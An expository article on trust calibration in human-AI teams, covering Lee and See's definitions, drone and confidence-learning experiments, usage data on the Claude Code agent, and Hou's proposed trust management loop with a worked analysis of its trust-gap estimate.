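# Trust management systems for human-AI teams: monitoring trust and adjusting AI behaviour to keep it calibrated

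## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

A trust management system is a proposed component of teams in which people work with artificial intelligence (AI). It estimates how much the human member trusts the AI, compares that with how much trust the AI deserves, and adjusts the AI's behaviour when the two differ. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces this mismatch to the 1980s, when studies of early computer decision aids found people following advice that was clearly wrong, while operators elsewhere ignored control systems they should have heeded.

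In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), volunteers used a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes. At each checkpoint they chose either "Auto", which left the inspection to the drone's software, or "Manual", which showed them the road image to judge for themselves. In fine weather the software was right 90 percent of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the software's accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. An indicator on the screen showed the fall. Across all groups, participants who inspected manually were right 81 percent of the time in fine weather and 86 percent in the storm.

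The sensible policy was therefore to use Auto before the storm and Manual during it. But the 28 participants who had only the indicator and the visible weather to guide them chose Manual at 15 percent of checkpoints in fine weather and 22 percent in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy dropped from 86 to 60 percent.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is the operator's behaviour of accepting the AI's output or leaving a task to it, such as by pressing Auto. Trust is the attitude that may lead the operator to do so. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later work still uses, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. The drone task involved both uncertainty and vulnerability.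 Participants never learned the correct answer at a checkpoint, so they could not be sure the software was right, and any mistake it made became a mistake in their own inspection.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. Lee and See distinguish these concepts using a sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A researcher who treats trust and reliance as the same thing will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

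Trustworthiness is a property of the AI. It describes how well the AI actually performs a given task and keeps to its instructions and limits. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, define it more technically as the degree to which a system operates according to its specifications and requirements. They add that trustworthiness depends on context. The same drone software deserved considerable trust at the sixth checkpoint and very little at the seventh. Some elements of trustworthiness, such as fairness and accountability, are much harder to quantify than a detection rate.

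An operator can't observe any of this directly and has to infer it. Lee and See group the evidence under performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The drone's indicator covered only performance.

### Over-trust, under-trust, misuse and disuse

Calibrated trust matches trustworthiness, over-trust exceeds it, and under-trust falls short of it. Lee and See call the shortfall "distrust", but Tielman and colleagues keep that word for something stronger, the belief that the other party may act against one's interests. By their definition, an operator can under-trust a drone without distrusting it.

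The corresponding failures of behaviour are misuse and disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

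According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers overlook how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose one road image in a thousand shows a dangerous collapse and a detector classifies 99 percent of images correctly. It will raise about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding to its actual record of false alarms, even though it is 99 percent accurate. They also describe "abuse" of automation, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so design or management decisions may be the cause of either.

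Over-trust does not always produce misuse. An operator who believed the drone was right 99 percent of the time in fine weather would have over-trusted it without harm, because Auto was still the better option. Over-trust becomes harmful when it changes the operator's choice, as it did once the storm came.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. The examples below use invented figures and, for convenience, put trust on the same scale as accuracy, so trust of 0.9 means the operator expects the drone to be right nine times in ten. However, Tielman and colleagues consider it an open question whether a questionnaire score for trust can be compared with a performance figure at all.

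*Calibration* is how closely trust matches capability. If the drone is right 50 percent of the time and the operator's trust is 0.9, trust is too high by 0.4. If the drone is right 90 percent of the time and trust is 0.6, trust is too low by 0.3.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the automation can do produces only a small change in trust. The table shows two operators who make different kinds of mistakes.

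| Weather | Drone's accuracy | Trust: good resolution, poor calibration | Trust: poor resolution, calibrated on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Overcast | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Storm | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The operator with poor resolution has an average trust of 0.70, which equals the drone's average accuracy, so they look well calibrated to anyone who checks only averages. But the drone's accuracy varies by 0.40 with the weather, while this operator's trust varies by only 0.04. If both operators are right 80 percent of the time by hand, neither will press Auto, and both give up ten points of accuracy in clear weather. Raising trust by 0.3 in all weather would fully correct the poorly calibrated operator's trust, but no uniform shift can correct the trust of the operator with poor resolution, who needs to learn how the weather affects the drone's accuracy.

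*Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity concerns the parts. Suppose the drone is right about potholes 95 percent of the time and about faded lane markings 55 percent of the time. An operator with one overall trust level of 0.75 under-trusts the pothole detector by 0.20 and over-trusts the lane-marking detector by the same amount. People can trust different parts to different degrees. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

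Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in reliability from moment to moment. If the drone's reliability is 0.9 at the first six checkpoints and 0.5 at the last six, during a storm, an operator whose trust follows the long-run average will finish the route with trust at 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. With high temporal specificity, trust would fall to about 0.5 soon after the thunder started. Temporal specificity includes reacting to a change in conditions before failures occur, which the participants with only the indicator mostly did not do.

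### When trust and reliance come apart

Trust is one of several influences on reliance. In Lee and See's model, trust combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation to shape a person's intention to rely on it, but lack of time can prevent the person from acting on that intention.

A busy operator may rely on an AI without trusting it. The drone experiment put participants under mild time pressure, giving them 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10, so inspecting all 22 manually would have taken about 550 seconds. Even a participant who thought the software worthless would have had to press Auto several times to finish in time.

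This weakens, but does not rule out, the inference that participants who kept pressing Auto over-trusted the drone. The same estimates allow for about 14 manual inspections, far more than the participants with only the indicator made. Okamura and Yamada also point out that other participants, who saw or heard a warning when they over-relied, switched to Manual more often despite the extra time. Haste therefore probably explains only part of the reliance on Auto.

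In the opposite case, a confident operator trusts the AI but does the work alone. If she correctly estimates the drone's accuracy at 0.90 and believes her own is 0.95, she will press Manual every time. If her real accuracy is 0.81, this is a mistake, but it comes from overestimating her own accuracy, and her trust in the drone is perfectly calibrated. Lee and See report evidence of this pattern. In one study, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that was modelled on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they felt sure of the way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

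Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and they note that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. The difference matters in practice for a trust management system because an operator's choices are among the easiest signals to record, but trust cannot be inferred from them alone.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." In the drone inspections during the storm, switching a checkpoint from Manual to Auto reduced the chance of a correct inspection from 86 to 50 percent. Persuading operators to trust the software more would therefore have made the inspection worse. In fine weather, more trust would have helped by moving the remaining manual inspections to software that did them better.

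Much of the research has nevertheless focused on raising trust. Tielman and colleagues describe the deliberate lowering of excessive trust as under-studied. They also suggest that calibration may not be worth the mental effort when a team has to work fast.

Even perfectly calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The trust chapter of the National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives two reasons, drawing on work by Chiou and Lee. First, the person and the AI may fail in the same cases. If a drone and its operator both fail on dark, blurred images, the operator has no better option even when they know exactly how good the drone is. Second, it can be right to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. For example, an inspector may be right to leave potholes to a mediocre detector in order to watch for a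 collapsing bridge. Calibrated trust is best understood as one input to a decision that also depends on the stakes and the alternatives.

### What makes a human and an AI a team

Tielman and colleagues use a common definition of a human-AI team, in which at least one human and one AI agent work towards a shared goal, with distinct roles and some interdependence. The drone and its operator fit this definition, but a writer and a spelling checker arguably do too, so it may be too broad.

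Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, object that such definitions are too abstract to tell a teammate from a tool. They take two features from the psychology of teams that make the distinction clearer. The first is interdependence, which ranges from members contributing separately, to taking turns, to all working on the problem together. The second is life span. A team normally forms on purpose and lasts for more than one interaction. By these standards the drone case is marginal, because the operator and software took turns and their partnership lasted less than nine minutes.

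Hughes and Habli applied a psychological taxonomy to 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found that the papers fell into five quite different types, from an AI assistant to groups working on a more equal footing. One study in this literature used the term "human-AI team" for a person and a face-recognition system deciding who could enter a building, and another used it for two people and an AI flying reconnaissance missions together.

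*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of collaboration frameworks, reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the label "teammate". He considers it an inaccurate metaphor that leads to bad design, because it blurs responsibility and encourages machines that imitate human sociability. He prefers "supertool", a powerful appliance under human control. The National Academies committee has a narrower concern about the shared goal. It warns that human and AI goals can diverge in fast-changing settings, and that people may then distrust a well-performing AI that is acting on information they do not have.

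Companies are deploying systems that fit the word "teammate" better than the drone does. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI agent that joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months and could act without being asked. They call this kind of system a "teammate" without implying personhood. Interviewees thought the agent should earn its autonomy step by step, which is a judgement about trust whether or not the agent is called a teammate.

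Lee and See's definition of trust requires only an agent on which a person depends, so an operator can over-trust a supertool as easily as a teammate. The distinction between the two matters more when deciding which evidence applies. According to Qadri and colleagues' account of the Hughes and Habli review, nearly half of the research on AI teammates concerns one person giving orders to one assistant, and Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely from one type of team to another. A result from nine minutes with a drone is therefore weak evidence about a colleague-like agent used for months.

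## Why calibrating trust once is not enough

The simplest way to calibrate trust is to do it once, before work begins. A trainer shows the operator what the AI does well and badly, or the developer publishes an accuracy figure, and the operator starts with roughly the right level of trust. For that level to stay right, four things would have to stay the same: the AI's trustworthiness, the operator's trust, how each party's behaviour affects the other's, and the amount of trust the work requires. There is evidence or good argument that each changes.

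### The AI changes

In the drone experiment, a change in the weather made the software unreliable. The National Academies committee describes another cause, concept drift, in which current situations come to differ from those in the AI's training. The software's old accuracy figure then no longer applies, even though nobody has changed the software.

AI developers also replace their models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Subscribers will have to switch to another model, although GPT-5.5 will remain available to developers through OpenAI's programming interface. A subscriber who has spent months learning which tasks GPT-5.5 handles well will find a different model in the same product. Even if it is better overall, the subscriber will not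 know where it fails. Trust that suited the old model could be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

OpenAI announced this change, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had no such notice in the spring of 2026, when they complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises the explanation Anthropic later published. The underlying model stayed the same, but three changes to the product around it each affected different users at different times. One of them, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made the screen appear frozen. Anthropic reports that it had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

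A notice tied to the model's name would not have alerted users to this. A single accuracy figure for the product would also have been wrong, because Claude Code deserved more trust from some users than from others on the same day.

### Trust changes without the AI changing

Trust changes with experience, and not always in the direction that performance justifies. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) recall an early study of theirs on people working with unmanned vehicles, in which trust rose with experience even though the robot made many mistakes.

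They also describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one faulty drone lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Participants supervised four drones whose software identified targets, and they could check the image before accepting an identification. For some participants, all four drones were always right. For others, three were always right and one was right only 70 percent of the time. Among participants who received information about each drone's performance, those with a faulty drone trusted the three perfect ones less, and checked them more often, than those whose drones all worked. They did trust the faulty drone least, so the information had some of its intended effect. The older controller experiments that Lee and See reviewed did not find that distrust spread in this way, so the effect evidently depends on the setting.

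One-time calibration is also difficult with new operators. According to *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019), people tend to expect a great deal of machines at first, and may then judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. A first-day briefing would therefore correct a level of trust that is about to change anyway.

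### Each act changes the next one

The National Academies committee criticises research that defines trust narrowly, as something that explains whether a person relies on a machine in a risky situation. It prefers to study trust as a process that develops over many interactions, and it borrows a model from Chiou and Lee in which the outcome of each exchange between a person and an automated agent influences the next. De Visser, Momen and colleagues build this idea into their definition of trust as an ongoing process in which one party adopts, and keeps revising, an "interaction policy" for dealing with another when there is risk. Such a policy could be "let it inspect the road, but check every tenth result". On this view, the attitude that Lee and See define as trust is the state of this process at one moment.

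Trust in an AI system not only varies but is transactional, meaning that the trust a person has today determines what evidence they will have tomorrow. Suppose an operator under-trusts a pothole detector and checks every result. Someone shows her its good record, and she starts checking one result in ten. Her trust is now calibrated, but she will also see only about a tenth of the detector's mistakes, so if its accuracy falls next month she will be slower to notice. An operator who gives up on the detector altogether sees none of its successes, so he has no reason to revise his low opinion.

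The AI's behaviour can also change in response to the operator. The committee suggests that *responsivity*, Chiou and Lee's term for how effectively automation adapts to the person and the situation, may be a more useful idea for teams than transparency or explanation alone. If an assistant asks for confirmation more often each time its operator overrules it, the operator's overrides make earlier descriptions of the assistant out of date.

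### Relationship equity

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues offer a theory of how such exchanges add up over months or years. Its central idea is *relationship equity*, "an emotional resource that predicts the degree of goodwill between two actors", either of which may be a machine. Each helpful act adds to this equity, and each harmful one reduces it. A failure may do little damage when equity is high, but even a small failure does harm when equity is negative.

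The theory draws on John Gottman's research on couples and on his point graph method, which plots the running total of positive minus negative expressions over time. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues suggest measuring equity as the area under that graph. In an invented example, a robot performs four helpful acts and one unhelpful act, each worth one point. If the unhelpful act comes last, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. If it comes first, they are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both relationships finish at 3, but the totals sum to 13 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a good start makes a large difference by this measure. Elsewhere, the paper defines equity as the difference between accumulated benefits and costs. The two relationships would then be equal, so anyone building the theory into a machine would have to choose between the two definitions.

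Trust is updated in the theory by two loops, which run continuously. *Passive calibration* is the ordinary one:

1. Each party predicts how trustworthy the other is.
2. It judges the risk of working together on the current terms and adopts a "trust stance", which is more open or more closed to letting the other perform the task.
3. It may adjust the terms, for example by agreeing that the robot must ask permission before starting a new task. Such formal agreements should be more common when equity is low.
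4. The next piece of joint work supplies new evidence. The difference between what a party predicted and what it observes is the miscalibration, and the party revises its stance to reduce it.

*Active calibration* adds a deliberate attempt to change the other party's view. The robot estimates its own performance and what the operator believes about that performance, then intervenes if the two differ, perhaps with an explanation, an apology or a warning. It may need to do this after an unexpected success as well as an unexpected failure, because a lucky success misleads the operator about the robot's ability as much as an accidental failure does.

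Active calibration can have side effects. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues expect that a robot that warns of a failure that then does not occur may downgrade itself unnecessarily and lose trust over time. They also describe loops in which one party tries to make up for a mistake the other never noticed and becomes frustrated when the effort is not acknowledged, which confuses the other and makes matters worse.

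This is a theory with numbered propositions for others to test. The paper describes it as not ready for computational implementation and deliberately leaves open how to measure trust. The evidence for equity comes mainly from couples and human teams, where the balance of positive to negative behaviour predicted satisfaction and team performance. Goodwill may also leave trust miscalibrated, because an operator with a long and pleasant history with a robot might forgive exactly the errors that show an update has made it worse.

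### Sudden breaks and slow drift

Much of the research on trust over time concerns events, such as a robot's mistake and the apology that follows. Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that trust also changes continuously, as teammates move closer or further away, or as a person's understanding of the situation improves or declines.

An earlier experiment that Webb and Hunt recount shows how sharply trust can break. Twenty-two participants worked with two wheeled robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, and in one condition the researchers deliberately cut communication with the robots. "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust," one participant said afterwards. Across the experiment, changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt propose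 using synchrony as an early warning that trust is falling when no one can identify a mistake. This is plausible, but the experiment included an obvious disruption, so it does not yet show that synchrony would reveal a decline in trust without such a disruption.

A much larger study of coding work found evidence of a slow change with no triggering event, although it measured what people did, not what they felt. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more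 requests.

Habit or fatigue could explain this as well as growing trust could, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check it had built. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on an initial warning, because vigilance started low and fell further without any event that would have prompted a reminder.

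### The work changes

Even if trust and trustworthiness both stayed constant, the amount of trust the work requires might change. Webb and Hunt point out that trust sufficient for one task may be insufficient for the next. A team may trust a slow rover to map an empty building alone. If the robot then comes across a civilian who needs help to leave, Webb and Hunt think a human should decide how to weigh the mission against the civilian's safety.

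Suppose, on an invented scale, that the operator's trust in the robot is 0.7 and that this level is warranted. Mapping requires trust of 0.6, and the decision about the civilian requires 0.95. Her trust is calibrated in both situations but high enough only for mapping. Persuading her to trust the robot more would close the gap, but she would then over-trust it. It is better to lower the level of trust required by giving her more control, one of the options in what Webb and Hunt call trust satisficing.

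This concerns the decision to rely on the robot more than trust itself. It still undermines one-time calibration, because people usually turn what they learn in training into rules about when to rely on the robot. The rule "let the robot work alone" can become outdated within a minute, even if the robot performs exactly as the trainer said it would.

Initial training is still useful. Webb and Hunt's framework begins with a survey of trust and a briefing before the mission. In the experiment with four drones, participants made the best use of checking when they had both training and continuing feedback. The argument is that even good initial calibration goes out of date, and does so sooner when the AI, the operator or the work is changing quickly.

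### Can people recalibrate by themselves?

If operators learned from experience to notice these changes and adjust their trust, there would be little need for a machine to manage it. There is good evidence that people can learn in this way, and some of the clearest is in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026).

Two hundred people, recruited online, took part in an experiment that lasted about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. The participant had to say whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so watching them closely was no help. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so always accepting its answers would have scored no better than chance. Participants could do well only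 by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to whether it was right.

Each participant met one of four kinds of AI. The table shows each kind's typical stated confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, calculated from the experiment's settings. It also shows how often participants judged each kind correctly.

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
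|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best policy was to accept an answer only when the stated confidence was above about 75 percent. Most participants worked out something close to this without being told. Participants accepted 62 percent of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end. By then they were also as accurate as people with the standard AI, so a consistent bias in the AI's confidence did no lasting harm to their accuracy.

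The reversed AI, which was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, was much harder for participants. In that condition, 44 percent failed to reach more than 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other conditions. Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to the answers and estimated that everyone began by expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. The successful learners reversed this expectation. The others came to treat the confidence figure as almost meaningless, which was better than believing it but still left them guessing.

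Experience can therefore correct trust even without a trust management system. But the experiment offered unusually good conditions for learning. Participants received the correct answer after every trial, and the AI made so many mistakes that a typical participant saw about 25 of them. An operator whose AI is right 99 percent of the time will encounter one mistake per hundred cases on average, and will learn of it only if someone checks. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. They also note that they tested a single session, and that real operators can often form their own judgement, which might make learning easier.

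Much real work lacks such feedback. A lawyer may not discover for years that an AI missed a clause in a contract, and an inspector who lets a drone check a road may never hear about the potholes it missed. Okamura and Yamada's drone task was about as long as this experiment but gave no feedback of this kind, and participants with only the indicator hardly adapted to the storm. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if feedback is the main reason people adjust their trust.

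This experiment also differs from the problem of keeping trust calibrated because each AI's confidence had a fixed meaning for all 50 trials. Participants learned a stable bias, so they never had to notice that the AI had changed and learn again. An operator would have to do both after a software update, and would make mistakes in the meantime. Those mistakes cost participants a cent each in the quiz, but in medical triage it would be unacceptable to accept 62 percent of the AI's wrong answers during the first ten cases while learning.

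### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Programmers often get feedback quickly because they can run their code and see whether it works, so programming is a good place to look for people adjusting their own trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

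Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5 percent of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users stopped it in around 9 percent. Because both rose, the first increase may not be over-trust growing with familiarity, though it looks like it.

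Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, automatic approval replaces one kind of oversight with another. Step-by-step approval may not have provided much oversight anyway, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands and users in general approve 97 percent of requests. A person who clicks "yes" every time is not supervising more closely than one who watches the work and sometimes stops it.

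More automatic approval can also correct under-trust. A rise in trust is only a problem if trustworthiness has not kept up. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Across all users, the agent's longest stretches of work grew steadily over a similar period, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that users were gradually learning to rely on existing abilities.

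These figures do not prove that experienced users are well calibrated. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Some interruptions have little to do with trust, since 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also compared accounts with different amounts of use. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared in February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

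Independent data suggest that counting interruptions misses most of the supervision users provide. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns but pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. They pushed back at similar rates even when the agent wrote all of the code. This suggests that they did not trust it blindly, but showing that their trust was calibrated would require checking whether they objected to the right things.

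Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has. In August 2026 it changed the product, announcing that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode that sends each action to an automatic check instead of to the user, unless the user had already set another default. Before this change, users who stopped approving each action had chosen to do so, which might reflect trust. Now many will stop because the default has changed, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence that they trust the agent.

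## The parts of a trust management system

Training gives operators a level of trust that suits the AI at the time. A trust management system would keep adjusting that level as they work. One of the most detailed designs comes from Ming Hou, a principal scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada. In *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, Hou calls the design's goal "trust-homeostasis", which means keeping the operator's trust at the level that the context and the AI's capability warrant.

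Homeostasis is a term from biology for how a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. The comparison with trust is imperfect because the right level of trust changes much more than a healthy body temperature does. For example, if a robot loses a sensor it depends on, the operator should trust it less.

### Seven requirements for the AI

The design builds on seven requirements from Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), which form the acronym in the paper's title, *IMPACTS*. Hou and colleagues reason that people trust a leader who has both capability and integrity, and that an autonomous machine needs the same two qualities.

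| Requirement | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Intention | Act in line with the operator's aims and with ethical norms |
| Measurability | Behave in ways that people can observe, measure and analyse for patterns |
| Performance | Work reliably, robustly and predictably |
| Adaptivity | Adjust to changes in the situation, the task and the operator's mental state, and protect the operator's time and attention |
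| Communication | Exchange intentions, actions and reasons with the operator in both directions |
| Transparency | Explain its behaviour at a suitable moment and in suitable detail |
| Security | Operate safely and withstand accidents and attacks |

Measurability is the most important requirement for managing trust, but the only one that Hou's later summary leaves undefined. In the 2021 paper, it covers measurements of the operator's trust in the machine and of the machine's trustworthiness. A trust management system has to compare the two, so it needs both measurements during the work. Hou and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to explore real-time measurement of trust, both the person's trust in the machine and the machine's trust in the person.

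Security is a partial exception to the demand for transparency. One argument, based on earlier work in information security, is that users need to be told how a system protects them, but that too much detail about its inner workings may reduce their trust.

An operator could still misjudge an AI that meets all seven requirements, which is the reason for adding a component that monitors trust.

### How the loop works

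The trust management system exchanges data with several other modules. An operator state monitor follows the person's condition, and a situation assessor follows the mission and its surroundings. In Hou's design, the loop runs as follows:

1. *Estimate the operator's trust.* Before the mission, the system calculates a value for dispositional trust, the operator's general attitude to automation. During the mission it adjusts this value for situational trust, which can vary with workload and the difficulty of the task. It also takes account of differences between the robot's expected and observed behaviour.
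2. *Estimate how much trust the robot deserves.* The system starts with how trustworthy the operator perceives the robot to be, including contextual information from the operator state monitor. It then corrects this figure using the robot's assessment of its own trustworthiness.
3. *Compare the two.* A module called the trust comparator does this.
4. *Request a change.* If the result passes an upper or lower threshold, the comparator sends a request to another module, the adaptation engine, with information about the kind of change required.
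5. *Choose a response.* The adaptation engine uses the operator state monitor and the situation assessor to infer why trust has changed, then selects a response. It can alter the interface, which is what the operator sees and hears, or the automation, which is the work the machine does on the operator's behalf.

If both estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1, the trust gap is H − M, where H is the estimate of the human's trust and M is the estimate of the trust the machine deserves. The gap is positive when the operator over-trusts the robot and negative when she under-trusts it. With a threshold of 0.15 in either direction, the system would ignore a gap of 0.10 and respond to a gap of 0.20. Without a threshold, it would respond to every small error in the estimates. Hou's summary gives no figures, so the numbers here and below are invented.

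### A robot that arrives late

In Hou's example, a robot reaches its planned location late because it lost its GPS signal and had to navigate with a slower inertial system, which works out the robot's position from its movements. Suppose H and M were both 0.80 before the delay. The operator, who doesn't know why the robot is late, now trusts it less, and H falls to 0.40. The robot can still reach its destinations, only more slowly, so M, the trust it deserves, falls to 0.60. The gap is −0.20, and the comparator sends a request.

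In Hou's example, the robot responds by apologising for being late and explaining that it lost its GPS signal. It offers to warn the operator in future as soon as it expects to miss an arrival time. It also suggests that she control it manually until the signal returns.

The explanation may raise the operator's trust, because it attributes the delay to a specific cause that need not affect everything else the robot does. Early warnings would make the robot more dependable, and so raise the trust it deserves. Manual control reduces how much the operator has to rely on the robot's navigation while the fault lasts, but raises neither the operator's trust nor the trust the robot deserves.

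Hou says the response is meant to restore the operator's trust. With these figures, a system that aims at homeostasis should restore trust to about 0.60 rather than fully to 0.80, because the robot warrants only 0.60 until the signal returns.

The design is less developed for over-trust. The comparator reacts to gaps in both directions, but Hou calls every response a "trust repair action", and the only example concerns lost trust. Suppose the robot loses its signal but happens to arrive on time. The operator's trust is still 0.80 but should be 0.60, a gap of +0.20. The operator needs a warning that the robot's navigation has got worse, not an apology. Such a warning is a form of trust dampening.

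Hou also limits the adaptation engine's responses, ruling out on ethical grounds any repair strategy in which the robot blames others or denies the fault. In practice, the system's inputs are limited to measures of trust that are sensitive enough and work in the field.

### Explanations and other kinds of trust management

The late robot explains its delay, but the design does more than an explanation feature. An ordinary explanation feature would display "GPS signal lost" whenever the signal dropped out, whether the operator's trust was 0.40 or 0.80. A trust management system would choose an explanation in response to a particular gap, then estimate the operator's trust again to see whether the gap had closed.

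Some explanation features adapt to the user. The IMPACTS requirement for transparency includes waiting to give an explanation until the operator's workload allows her to take it in. But a feature that adapts only to workload does not estimate her trust, so it cannot detect that she already trusts the robot too much.

In computer security, "trust management" usually refers instead to deciding whether to grant a request based on credentials such as cryptographic keys and certificates. A robot might use such a method to check that an order really came from its operator. The check does not depend on how much the operator trusts the robot.

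Akiyoshi's *Human AI Collaboration for Trust Management* uses the phrase more broadly, to cover explainable AI, the common sense and intuition that teams rely on when collaboration breaks down, and institutions such as citizen advisory boards and technical standards. Such institutions may help the public trust a technology, but they do not track an individual operator's trust during a mission.

### Where the estimate of deserved trust comes from

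To judge whether an operator trusts a robot too much or too little, the system needs a standard that does not depend on her trust. Hou's design starts with her perception of the robot as the standard, then corrects it using the robot's self-assessment. The summary does not specify how strong this correction is.

The strength of the correction makes a large difference. Let P be the trustworthiness the operator perceives, S the robot's self-assessment and w the weight on the operator's perception. One simple rule would be:

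M = wP + (1 − w)S

An operator's trust depends heavily on how trustworthy she thinks the robot is, so suppose that P equals H. The gap then becomes:

H − M = (1 − w)(H − S)

The comparator therefore measures only part of the disagreement between the operator and the robot. In the example of the late robot, the operator's trust is 0.40 and the robot's accurate self-assessment is 0.60. If the two views have equal weight, the operator's low trust pulls M, the standard for judging that trust, down to 0.50. The gap is then −0.10, which is within the threshold, so the system does nothing.

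Setting w to zero would solve this problem, but the result would then depend entirely on the robot's self-assessment. This works for a missing GPS signal, which the robot's software can detect. A receiver that reports a false position is more dangerous because the robot's self-assessment may stay at 0.80, and so may the trust of an operator watching the false position on a map. M is then 0.80 whatever the weight, and the gap is zero. If the robot deserves trust of only 0.30, the system has missed over-trust of 0.50.

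The estimate of the operator's trust has a similar problem because it includes differences between the robot's expected and observed behaviour. The system might lower H because the robot was late, even if the operator never noticed the delay. Using the robot's performance to estimate her trust, or her opinion to estimate the robot's trustworthiness, can make a real gap between trust and trustworthiness look smaller.

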